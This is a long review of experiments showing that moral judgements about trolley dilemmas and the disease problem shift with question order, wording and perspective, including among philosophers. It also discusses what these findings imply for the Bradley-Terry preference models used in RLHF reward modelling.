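# How moral judgements shift with order, framing and context, and what this means for modelling human values

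## What is being measured, and what a preference model assumes

A moral judgement is a person's answer to a question about whether an act is right, wrong or permissible, or about what someone should do. Psychologists have known since at least the 1990s that these answers can change while the act stays the same. Suppose a researcher asks a woman whether a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people onto a side track where it will kill one. She says yes. Suppose the researcher had instead asked first about a case in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. She rejects pushing him, and then also rejects diverting the trolley, although the diverting case is described in exactly the same words in both versions of the interview.

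Such shifts matter to philosophers because many of them treat judgements about cases as evidence for or against moral theories. They matter to psychologists because the same answers are used to measure lasting traits. They now also matter to AI developers, who fit mathematical models to people's judgements to train systems on what people value. A value here is something a person cares about across many cases. Developers see only judgements, each of which is one answer on one occasion, and have to infer the values from them.

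### The cases and the two effects

The diverting case is called Switch and the pushing case is called Push. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, invented cases where harming one person would save several others. Most people accept diverting the trolley and most reject pushing the man, although the same number of people die in each case. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced an early version of the trolley case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson's articles from 1976 onwards made it the subject of its own literature.

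The details of the trolley cases vary between studies. In Andow (2019), *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, a bystander presses a button in both Switch and Push. The button redirects the trolley in Switch, and in Push it moves a platform that carries the victim onto the track. Andow uses a separate case, Physical, for the shove by hand from a bridge. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, keep the name Push for the shove by hand (their victim is a hiker with a heavy backpack) and add a case called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. In all these cases except Switch, the victim's body stops the trolley.

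Studies also differ in the questions they ask. Schwitzgebel and Cushman ask for a rating from 1, "extremely morally good", to 7, "extremely morally bad". Other researchers ask for a yes or no answer. A "changed judgement" can therefore be a one-point shift in a rating or a switch from judging an act permissible to judging it impermissible, and the size of an effect means little without knowing which was measured.

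An order effect is a change in the answer to a question caused by which questions came before it. The woman's two answers to Switch are an example. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts in different words. The standard example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman use a version in which a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Some participants read that Program A saves 200 people for certain, while Program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programs with the outcomes given as deaths, so that under Program A 600 people die. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

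### Three reasons why two answers can differ

Someone who accepts Switch and rejects Push has not necessarily made a mistake. The man's death is the means of saving the five in Push, but a side effect in Switch. Defenders of the Doctrine of the Double Effect, a traditional moral principle, hold that this difference matters morally, while utilitarians, who judge acts by their outcomes, deny it. Whoever is right, the person is responding to a feature of the act, and a good model of her values should reproduce the difference in her answers.

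The case is different if her answer to Switch depends on whether Push came first, because the act is the same and only its context has changed. If the order of questions is morally irrelevant, her answer contains an error. The error is also systematic, since in several of the experiments that Andow reviews, people rate Switch lower after Push than before it. Asking more people in the same order would not remove it.

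Finally, she might say yes on Monday and no on Thursday for reasons that don't recur. Her attention may have wandered, or she may have been close to undecided. This variation is random, and averaging over many answers does remove it.

All of these appear in a data set as two answers that disagree. Random assignment helps with part of the problem. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether each participant sees Push first, and the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the order made the difference. No experiment can establish whether an influence is morally relevant, because that takes an argument. A neutral term is therefore useful. Context sensitivity is any systematic dependence of a judgement on its surroundings, whether or not those surroundings ought to count.

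Even the irrelevance of order is disputed. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, think it too hasty to conclude that earlier cases are irrelevant to later ones. Perhaps thinking about Push made the woman realise that she objects to killing one person to save five by any method. If so, her second answer to Switch is better informed than her first. Or perhaps she had just said no to Push and wanted to seem consistent, in which case her recorded answer would be the same "no".

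Whether variation counts as systematic or random also depends on what the researcher recorded. If a data set does not record the order of the questions, an order effect is indistinguishable from noise.

### Comparing people with others and with themselves

In a between-subjects design, researchers put different people in different conditions and compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, the same people go through every condition. Two of Andow's experiments show why this choice matters. He asked participants whether the fact that an act would prevent five deaths counts in favour of it. One might expect everyone to agree that it does in every trolley case. In the first experiment, each of 199 participants saw a single case. Among those who read about Abigail (others read versions addressed to "you"), 90% agreed for Switch and 69% for Push. This difference between groups does not show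 which participants would answer the two cases differently. So Andow ran a second experiment in which 204 participants each judged both Switch and Physical, and 20% gave inconsistent answers.

In an order experiment, each participant usually judges both cases, but a person can meet Switch for the first time only once. Researchers therefore compare the two orders across different groups, and can only infer that some people, like the woman in the opening example, would answer differently depending on the order. Suppose 80% of one group accept Switch when it comes first, and 60% of the other group accept it after Push. Ignoring chance differences between the groups, at least 20% of people would answer differently under the two orders. The true share could be higher if some people shift in the opposite direction and cancel others out, and the data do not show whose answers would change.

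To learn how steady individuals are, researchers ask the same people the same question again, days or weeks later. They often summarise the results with the test-retest correlation, the correlation between people's answers on the two occasions. It is 1 when the two sets of answers, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation doesn't detect a shift that everyone shares, so it would still be 1 if every participant's rating dropped by exactly one point. A more direct measure is response instability, which is how often one person gives different answers to the same question on different occasions.

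### From choices to scores

A preference model is a mathematical model that gives options scores so as to predict which of them a person will choose or rate higher. The one that AI developers use most is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a choice between A and B it takes this form:

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = s(A) − s(B)

Here P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A, P(B) is the probability that she chooses B, and the two add up to 1. The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B). The right-hand side is the difference between the scores.

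If A, "divert the trolley", has a score of 1.1 and B, "leave it alone", has a score of 0, the gap is 1.1. The odds of choosing A are then e to the power 1.1, or about 3 to 1, so the person diverts the trolley about 75% of the time. A gap of 2.2 gives odds of about 9 to 1, or 90%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the odds, because the formula uses only the difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists have long used the same equation to model consumers' choices. Economists call it a binary logit model and call the scores utilities.

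In practice, the analyst starts with observed choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. If people chose A over B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(75/25), which is again about 1.1. With many options, the scores have to fit all the comparisons at once, and sometimes no set of scores can. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so A would need a higher score than itself.

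Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model to train language models. Paid annotators read a prompt and two responses from a language model, and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model to their choices. This is typically a neural network that assigns a single number to a prompt and response, and the developer adjusts it until the numbers, put through the Bradley-Terry formula, make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes all these steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preference data set usually consists of many records, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Annotators often choose in a hurry and are sometimes unsure what the question means, but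 the records don't include this or the instructions they were given.

### What the model takes for granted

Applied to one person's moral judgements, the Bradley-Terry model rests on three assumptions:

- The person has a score for each option.
- The score is the same on every occasion.
- Departures from the choice that the scores favour are random.

The model allows for some changes of mind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes observed preferences as "a noisy reflection" of underlying strengths, and noise implies that some answers will change. If a person chooses to divert 75% of the time, and her answers on two occasions are independent, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. For someone who diverts 90% of the time, the figure is 18%. The model therefore predicts a fair amount of instability for close calls.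 But it cannot account for a person whose 75% becomes 40% whenever Push comes first, because one gap between two fixed scores yields one probability.

The assumption that a score exists is harder to test, because the model will produce one regardless. Suppose one person has thought hard about Switch and finds the two options exactly balanced, while another has no view and answers to be polite. Both say yes half the time, so the model gives both a gap of zero. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no view a non-attitude. A constructed preference falls between a settled view and a non-attitude. The person forms it while answering, from whatever considerations are salient at that moment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data contain real preferences, accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth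 training on. They object that Bradley-Terry-type models do not distinguish this annotator from one with no preference, or from one whose answers follow the wording or the order of presentation.

Choices are also harder to interpret when they come from many people, as they do in RLHF. A 75% preference for A may mean that everyone mildly prefers A, or that three people in four are certain of A and the fourth is certain of B. The between-subjects experiments had the same ambiguity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot recover the mix of preferences in such a group, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

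None of this would surprise people who use the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, presents it as a local approximation, not as a claim that human values are literally numbers on a scale. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise treat the assumptions as holding to varying degrees. They expect preferences to be stable where one response is clearly better, and much less stable where annotators must judge harm, political neutrality or controversial advice. Moral judgements are mostly of the less stable kind, so it matters which of the three assumptions are consistent with the evidence about them, and what a model's scores can still represent where an assumption fails.

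## Experiments that change the order of the questions

Researchers can test whether people's judgement of a case is stable by keeping the case the same and changing what people read before it. Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill published an early set of such experiments in 1996. They gave some participants a series of dilemmas in one order and others the same series in reverse, and asked how strongly they agreed with each proposed act, from −5 to +5. One series contained Switch and two medical cases in which a healthy person dies so that five patients can live. Doctors scan his brain in one case and remove his organs in the other. Mean agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came after the medical cases, while ratings of the medical cases hardly changed.

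Petrinovich and O'Neill tested all three dilemmas together and found no significant effect of order. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the ratings of each dilemma separately and found that the drop for Switch was significant. In another 1996 series, made up entirely of trolley cases, order shifted the ratings of Switch but not those of Push.

A pattern found by reanalysing old data may be an accident of where the researcher looked, but others had also found this one. In a 2008 study by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of participants accepted diverting the trolley when Switch came first, and 78% did so after Push. Acceptance of Push was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. Tania Lombrozo came across the effect in 2009 while studying the role of people's explicit moral commitments. Her participants also found diverting less permissible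 after Push than before it.

### Switch moves more than Push

Wiegmann and colleagues then designed an experiment based on the pattern. They put three further cases, called Trap, Redirect and Run Over, between Push and Switch, so that each case differed only slightly from its neighbours. In every case a railway employee named Karl can save three workers, but doing so will kill one stranger. Participants rated whether he should do it on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely").

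A pilot study with 100 students, each of whom rated a single case, gave a baseline for what people think of each case when nothing comes before it. Another 50 participants then rated all five cases on a computer that did not let them go back and change an answer. Half went from Switch to Push and half from Push to Switch. The mean ratings in the study by Wiegmann and colleagues were as follows:

| Case | Rated alone | Switch first, Push last | Push first, Switch last |
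|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who began with Switch stayed fairly close to the baseline throughout, but people who began with Push rated every later case far below it. About 70% of the Push group ended up saying that Karl should not divert the train, while about 70% of the Switch group said that he should. So the order changed the majority verdict as well as the strength of feeling.

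The individual answers show that this happened because people were much more likely to carry a "no" over to the next case than a "yes". Of the 25 people who began with Push, 20 rejected pushing, and only three of those 20 moved to agreement later in the sequence. Of the 17 who began by accepting Switch, 11 had moved to disagreement by the time they reached Push.

Wiegmann and colleagues suspect that the effect was unusually strong because the steps between cases were small, so participants could never easily see the new case as different in kind from Push. This is a guess, since they did not vary the size of the steps, and groups of 25 give imprecise estimates. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, ran the two-case version with 162 people recruited online. Ratings of Switch fell by 0.60 standard deviations after Push, compared with roughly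 0.95 in the five-case experiment, and ratings of Push did not detectably change.

Because of this asymmetry, an analyst could not correct for order by adding a fixed amount to every judgement that came second. An amount large enough to correct the Switch judgements would distort the Push ones.

Order may also have shaped the philosophical literature. In Thomson's Loop case, the side track curves back to the main line, so the diverted trolley would still kill the five if the body of the man on the side track did not stop it. His death is a means of saving them, as in Push. Yet many philosophers think diverting is permissible in Loop, which is a problem for the Doctrine of the Double Effect.

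In 2008 the philosopher Michael Otsuka raised the possibility that people judge the killing in Loop permissible because Thomson introduced the case alongside Switch. In a passage he later posted as a comment on Schwitzgebel (2012), *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, he described an informal test with students who had not yet met Switch. He showed them a case like Push and then a looping case, and most of those who raised their hands thought the killing impermissible in both. In 2012 Matthew Liao and colleagues tested Loop experimentally, and participants judged it more permissible after Switch than after Push. Schwitzgebel replied to Otsuka that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published trolley papers and had seen no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend.

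### Philosophers who know the cases

One might expect philosophers who have thought about trolley cases for years to answer them the same way in any order. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared philosophers with academics from other fields and with non-academics. *The Philosopher in the Theater* (Cushman and Greene, 2011) reports that there were about 280 philosophers, all with a graduate degree in philosophy.

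Participants judged pairs of cases in varying order. Some pairs were like Switch and Push, and others tested moral luck, or whether someone deserves more blame because chance made the result worse. For example, one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl. Other pairs contrasted actions with omissions, such as snatching a life vest from a drowning person and failing to offer him one.

Schwitzgebel (2011) reports that 54% of philosophers gave both trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. The corresponding figures were 55% and 71% for other academics and 53% and 68% for non-academics. The effect was similar among the 91 respondents with a philosophy PhD and a competence in ethics, whose figure rose from 50% to 75%. The moral luck and action-omission pairs also produced order effects of about the same size in philosophers as in everyone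 else. Schwitzgebel later explained that the action-omission results were messy because the two scenarios had order effects in opposite directions.

At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether, in general, using one person's death as a means of saving several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing one person's death as a side effect of saving them. Anyone who answers "worse" endorses the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first.

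The gap widened when the researchers also considered the order of the moral luck pair. When both orders encouraged people to judge the paired cases differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both orders encouraged people to judge them alike. Among PhDs with a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. By this point every philosopher had read every case, and the doctrine is one of the best known in the field.

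Schwitzgebel concludes that many of these philosophers judged the cases under the influence of order and then chose a principle that fitted, rather than applying a settled one. But the results were mixed from the start. Order affected philosophers' endorsement of the principles about double effect and moral luck, but not of the one about actions and omissions. The pattern was reversed among non-philosophers.

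In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would shrink the order effect. They recruited 497 philosophers and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, the version with a lever and a trapdoor. The researchers asked half of them to reflect before answering, by thinking about arguments on both sides and about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. These participants had to wait 15 seconds after each case before the question appeared. They took a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others.

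On the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and higher numbers are worse, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Push and Drop moved the other way, Push from 5.5 to 5.2 and Drop from 4.8 to 4.3. About 700 people rated Push, enough to detect a small shift that earlier experiments could easily have missed. Order therefore affects judgements of both Switch and Push, but it affects Switch more.

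The instructions to reflect changed people's answers. Of those who received them, 39% rated the two cases alike, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases affected the reflective group just as much. Order also affected philosophers no less than other academics, although the sample was large enough to detect quite a small difference. About 77% of the philosophers were familiar with trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40% reported having had a stable opinion about them beforehand, and 20% claimed expertise, but none of these groups showed a smaller order effect.

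Specialists in ethics seemed to shift even more than other philosophers. The share who rated the two cases alike was 26% with Switch first and 56% with Switch second, compared with 42% and 52% among the other philosophers. However, the analysis included only 99 specialists and the difference between the groups was not significant, so it doesn't establish that studying ethics makes people's judgements less stable. Fifteen seconds is also little time to reflect, and longer reflection on the cases might have a different effect. But the result does count against the idea that years of earlier reflection protect philosophers from order effects.

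Later studies by other researchers have confirmed the findings about philosophers, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

### The disease problem

Participants in the 2015 study also answered differently worded versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, which offers a choice between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and taking a one in four chance of saving them all. Both programmes save 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect of the wording by proposing that people treat outcomes as gains or losses. On their account, people prefer a sure gain to a gamble but will gamble to avoid a sure loss, and the wording determines which they think they are facing.

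Each participant answered one problem about the disease and one about a nuclear meltdown that was expected to kill 600 people. One problem described lives saved and the other described deaths, in random order. On the first problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Reflection did not detectably reduce the gap. Neither did familiarity with framing effects or expertise on them, which 13% of the philosophers claimed to have.

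Order affected choices here too. On the second problem, people's choices moved towards those of participants who had seen the opposite wording first. Someone who had just gambled to avoid deaths was more willing to gamble again when the next problem described lives saved.

The psychologist David Mandel has defended people whose answers change with the wording. They may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The two descriptions are then not equivalent, and it is reasonable to answer them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should produce the same gap on the second problem, which used the same wording, but the gap there was smaller. Experts on framing would presumably also know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

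The 2012 finding that order affected philosophers' endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect did not reappear in 2015, when 59% endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. However, only 66 philosophers were in the condition closest to the original experiment, too few to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. There is therefore much better evidence that order influences judgements about cases than that it influences endorsement of general principles.

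### Three explanations, and the data that separate them

Petrinovich and O'Neill thought that the strength of a person's first response influences the strength of later ones. This doesn't explain the asymmetry because, as Wiegmann and colleagues point out, a strong "yes" would then influence later responses as much as a strong "no".

One proposal explains the order effect by emotion. It draws on brain-imaging studies by the psychologist Joshua Greene, which found more activity in regions associated with emotion when people considered cases like Push than cases like Switch. On this account, a person who reads Push first feels a strong aversion to shoving a man to his death. The feeling lingers when she turns to Switch and makes diverting the trolley seem wrong as well. If she reads Switch first, she feels little and compares the numbers of deaths, but having done so doesn't stop Push from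 arousing the aversion. The account predicts that an upsetting first case will lower ratings of the next one, and that the order effect should fade as the cases become less upsetting.

Another proposal is that people want their answers to be consistent. A participant who has said that it is wrong to push the man gives a matching answer when she meets a similar case. On its own, this predicts equal shifts in both directions. Schwitzgebel adds that people hold their judgement of Push more firmly, so judging Push first makes them harsher on Switch, but judging Switch first often doesn't make them more lenient on Push. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest a variant in which the asymmetry comes from the need to justify a prohibition. People who forbid something look for a reason, perhaps "you must not kill an innocent person", which applies equally well to the next case. People who permit something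 rarely feel that they have to explain why.

Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed a different mechanism in 2014, which Mihailov and colleagues set out in detail. It concerns the causal paths from the act to its results. Switch has two, because pulling the lever saves the five and separately kills the one. Push has a single path, which runs from the shove through the man's death to the rescue of the five. A person who starts with Switch attends to the path from the act to the rescue. When she looks for a matching path in Push, she finds the man's death in the middle of it, so her favourable view of Switch does not transfer. A person who starts with Push attends to the path from the act to the death. Switch contains a matching path, which now stands out, so she judges pulling the lever more harshly. On this account, the order effect depends on the causal structure of the two cases, whether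 or not they arouse emotion.

Wiegmann and Waldmann tested the emotion explanation with a case in which the agent pushes the five people off the track. The five survive, but the train runs on and kills someone further down the line. If emotion from Push carries over, it should lower ratings of this case too. Their causal-path account predicts no transfer, because the path highlighted in each case has no match in the other. They found no order effect between the two cases, but this is a null result from a single comparison.

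Another way to test the emotion account is to remove the physical shove. Mihailov and colleagues paired Switch with a trapdoor case and found that the gap between the two still depended on the order. This evidence was thin, since neither case's own ratings changed significantly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study offers better evidence. The share of people who rated Drop and Switch alike rose from 46% with Switch first to 70% with Drop first. For Push and Switch, it rose from 24% with Switch first to 45% with Push first. The odds of rating the two cases alike rose by almost the same factor in both pairs, so the effect did not depend on the shove. A defender of the emotion account could answer that dropping a man in front of a train is upsetting enough to produce the effect without one.

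Mihailov and colleagues therefore removed the people as well. In their teacup version of Switch, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and a person can divert it so that it smashes only one. In their version of Push, the person can stop a toy truck only by throwing a cup at it. These cases have the same causal paths as the originals but hardly any emotional charge, so the causal-path account predicts the usual asymmetric effect and the emotion account predicts none.

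The results did not cleanly match either prediction. When 333 participants judged whether the act broke a household rule against breaking teacups, order made no difference. When another 311 judged whether the cup should be sacrificed, order changed their judgements of both cases. They rated diverting 0.45 standard deviations less acceptable after throwing, and throwing 0.27 standard deviations more acceptable after diverting. To test whether order has no effect on questions about rules in general, the researchers went back to human victims and asked whether the act broke the rule not to kill. The familiar asymmetric pattern returned, although the change for Switch fell just short of significance.

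Mihailov and colleagues think that their results favour the causal-path account overall, and suggest that causal paths matter less to people when only objects are at stake. That is possible, but they added the qualification after seeing the results. The wish for consistency explains the two-way shift more directly. Few people have firm views about sacrificing teacups, so their judgement of whichever case comes second can shift. This explanation also fits the disease and meltdown problems, where choices moved towards the opposite frame in both directions and there was no difference in causal path to transfer.

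None of these experiments measured how firmly people held each judgement, so supporters of the consistency account can call a judgement firm whenever it fails to move. They also need to explain why the case of pushing one man onto the track had no influence on judgements about pushing five people off it. Participants may not have seen the two cases as similar, but then the account also needs an independent measure of similarity. Emotion carried over from Push is the weakest of the three explanations on present evidence. The data are not enough to distinguish between the other two, and both could contribute.

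### Can an order effect be a reasonable change of mind?

All three explanations describe mechanisms that can produce good judgements or bad ones. A person who rejects Push, works out why and then applies her reason to Switch has done what moral philosophers recommend. Horne and Livengood build on this thought in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*. They criticise the argument that our judgements about cases are unreliable because order influences them. They hold that the argument's normative principle, that sensitivity to order makes a judgement unreliable, is ambiguous. On one reading, they argue, the evidence that order influences our judgements is good but the principle is false. On the other, the evidence is weak, and the principle would also imply that deliberation, testimony, memory and perception are unreliable.

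The ambiguity is clearer if we consider what each participant knows when she answers. Someone who rates Switch first has considered one case, while someone who rates it after Push has considered two. If Push gave the second person a reason to judge Switch differently, the difference between them is no more suspicious than the difference between jurors who have heard one witness and jurors who have heard two. If people had considered both cases and still disagreed because of the order, the difference would be much harder to excuse. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, forbids such differences because, as Sarnoff (2025) notes in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, it implies that the order in which evidence arrives should not matter.

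Learning from cases, as Horne and Livengood propose, could produce roughly the observed asymmetry. If Push bears on Switch, then Switch should also bear on Push, but not necessarily as strongly. A person who is sure that pushing is wrong and unsure about diverting has good reason to let her view of Push guide her view of Switch, and much less reason to do the opposite.

It would also mean that people who began with Switch should want to revise their answer once they have thought about Push. The trolley ratings cannot show whether they do, because participants rated each case as they came to it. In the five-case experiment, the computer prevented them from going back.

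The question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect comes closer to a fair test, since participants answered it after reading all the cases. The 2012 gap between 70% and 28% is hard to explain as learning, because both groups had the same information. That gap would be the strongest evidence against Horne and Livengood, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman could not reproduce it. The 2015 figures were 59% and 62%, which is what Horne and Livengood would expect.

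The philosophers' familiarity with the cases is a more serious difficulty. Most of them knew about trolley problems before the experiment, so Push could hardly have given them new information about Switch, yet order affected them as much as it affected people who were new to the cases. Horne and Livengood's defenders could say that reading Push reminded the philosophers of a consideration they already accepted but were not thinking about. The change would then be reasonable in a sense, but their answer to Switch would still depend on what they happened to have in mind.

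A direct test would ask participants to rate Switch again after judging both cases. If those who began with Switch lowered their ratings to the level of those who began with Push, the original difference would look like learning. If the two groups still disagreed, only the order could explain it, because both would have the same information.

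## Experiments that change the wording or the circumstances

Psychologists have reported that people's moral judgements change with the language of the question, a bitter taste in the mouth, and several other influences that seem to have nothing to do with the act being judged. Thinking about Push might give a person a reason to judge Switch differently, but it is harder to see how these influences could. Some of the effects have held up in larger experiments, while others have almost disappeared.

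### Lives saved or lives lost

Lewis Petrinovich and colleagues tested the wording of the trolley problem in 1993. According to *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of such experiments on the Effective Altruism Forum, half the participants read that throwing the switch would result in the death of one innocent person and that doing nothing would result in the death of five. The other half read that throwing the switch would save five people and that doing nothing would save one. The wording changed how strongly people agreed with the options in both samples, one of 361 people and the other of 60.

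Psychologists call this a valence framing effect, because one description mentions good outcomes and the other bad ones. But the trolley wordings are not perfectly matched. The first mentions only the people who would die and the second only those who would live, so they draw attention to different people, even though everyone has read the whole story. The wordings of the disease problem are better matched, at least for readers who take its numbers as exact.

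*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. It measured the effect of wording with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. In experiments that gave the two wordings to different people, d averaged 0.50.

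That average is probably too high. Small experiments give imprecise estimates, so some should overstate an effect and others understate it. McDonald and colleagues found many small experiments with large effects but few with small effects. They also found a cluster of results that were only just statistically significant. They suspect that journals had rejected weaker results, or that researchers had adjusted their analyses until the results were significant. To estimate the average without this bias, they used trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical results until the small experiments are spread evenly around the average. Adding 93 such results lowered d to 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

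If answers under both wordings follow bell curves of the same width, an effect of 0.22 means that about 59% of the people who get the more favourable wording will give a higher rating than the average person who gets the other one, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On a yes-or-no question that divides opinion evenly, roughly 54% would say yes under one wording and 46% under the other. The uncorrected figure of 0.50 would mean about 60% and 40%. Tversky and Kahneman's original result was far larger than either, with a d of about 1.35. In their experiment, 72% chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 22% did when they read about deaths.

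As in the order experiments, a gap of eight or nine percentage points is only the minimum share of people whose answers depend on the wording. McDonald and colleagues criticise Joanna Demaree-Cotton's 2016 meta-analysis on this point, because she concluded from the differences between groups that about 80% of people's moral intuitions do not change with the frame.

The corrected figure also has weaknesses. Trim-and-fill treats a shortage of small experiments with small effects as a sign of missing results, but the same shortage would appear if researchers with few participants tended to choose cases known to produce strong effects. The average also combines very different results, with about 80% of the variation between experiments beyond what chance would produce.

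Most of the evidence comes from the disease problem. Of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original problem, 91 from modified versions with, for example, another catastrophe or a different number of lives, and 36 from all other scenarios. Participants in the disease problem choose between programmes that differ in risk, so their answers may reveal more about their attitudes to risk than about their moral views. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* leaves the disease experiments out because its author suspects that people simply fail to work out what the options imply. However, the effect also appeared when no lives were at risk. It averaged 0.43 in those 25 results, which was not significantly lower than the 0.51 for the rest.

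There is good evidence that wording affects choices between programmes that put lives at risk. There is much less evidence about its effect on other moral judgements, and McDonald and colleagues give no corrected estimate for those judgements alone.

### Judging yourself or someone else

Experimenters can also change who performs the act. In 2008 Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz gave undergraduates a version of Switch in which either "you" or a man called John stands next to the switch. Of those who imagined themselves there, 65% thought it permissible to throw the switch, compared with 90% of those who read about John. Psychologists call this an actor-observer effect.

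Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, gave the same case to 49 professional philosophers and found the opposite. Of these, 89% thought the act permissible for themselves and 64% thought it permissible for John. A second case, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, produced a similar reversal. A visitor to a South American town finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and the captain offers to release the other nineteen if the visitor shoots one. Among 40 undergraduates, 19% thought they would be morally obliged to shoot, while 53% thought a visitor named Jim would be. Among 62 philosophers, the figures were 36% for themselves and 9% for Jim.

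Few moral theories permit an act for you and forbid it for everyone else in the same position. Tobia and colleagues consider the objection that philosophers may believe they have better motives than Jim or John, which would be a morally relevant difference between the two versions. They answer that anyone who raises this objection must show that philosophers believe this and that the belief is true.

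The reply may be unnecessary, because the effect is now in doubt. If the 49 philosophers were split about evenly between the two versions, the gap of 25 percentage points amounts to about six people. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested the effect in a large online study of moral philosophers and laypeople, which they summarise on Daily Nous. They found no significant difference in either group, concluded that the effect probably does not exist, and cited another failed replication.

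Horvath and Wiegmann's study covered five biases, each adapted to a moral scenario. Besides the actor-observer effect and the disease problem, they tested:

- a choice between wordings about people saved and people killed
- mental accounting, in which people treat equal losses differently depending on how they group them
- the decoy effect, in which an irrelevant extra option changes how people compare the others

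Their test of saving and killing is close to a trolley case. A shark is heading for five swimmers. Carl can draw it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. Participants rated whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" the five swimmers being saved in one wording and the fisherman being killed in the other.

Each participant saw either the favourable or the unfavourable version of all five scenarios. Across the five scenarios combined, framing had a significant effect in both groups. The effect looked smaller in the philosophers, but the difference between the groups was not significant. The disease problem had the largest effect. By the usual two-sided test, it was the only scenario with a significant effect on the philosophers, while laypeople also responded to the wording of the shark case. By a more lenient one-sided test, the philosophers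 showed three of the five effects and the laypeople four.

Horvath and Wiegmann take the shark case as a sign that moral philosophers sometimes have a real advantage over laypeople. When Schwitzgebel asked in the comments below the post how secure the differences between the groups were, Wiegmann conceded that the shark-case difference would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests, though he would bet that it replicates. The design may also have strengthened some of the effects. Everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, each participant saw the same slant throughout, and earlier experiments with the disease problem showed that one frame can influence answers to the next question. This makes the absence of an actor-observer effect more convincing, since that scenario came fourth, after three others that could have strengthened the effect.

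### Dilemmas in a foreign language

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave Push to 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel, randomly assigning each to read it in their native language or in one they had learned later. Of those who read it in their native language, 20% chose to push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign language. In the Israeli group, which had only 18 members, the figures were 10% and 75%. Without that group, the overall figures were 21% and 31%.

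People who struggle with a language might answer more or less at random, which would push a low percentage towards 50%. Costa and colleagues tested this explanation by giving both Push and Switch to another 725 students. Random answers should have lowered acceptance of Switch, which was 81% in a native language. Instead, it was 80% in a foreign language, while the share who would push the man rose from 18% to 44%. Native English speakers were more willing to push in Spanish, and native Spanish speakers were more willing in English, so the languages themselves were not responsible.

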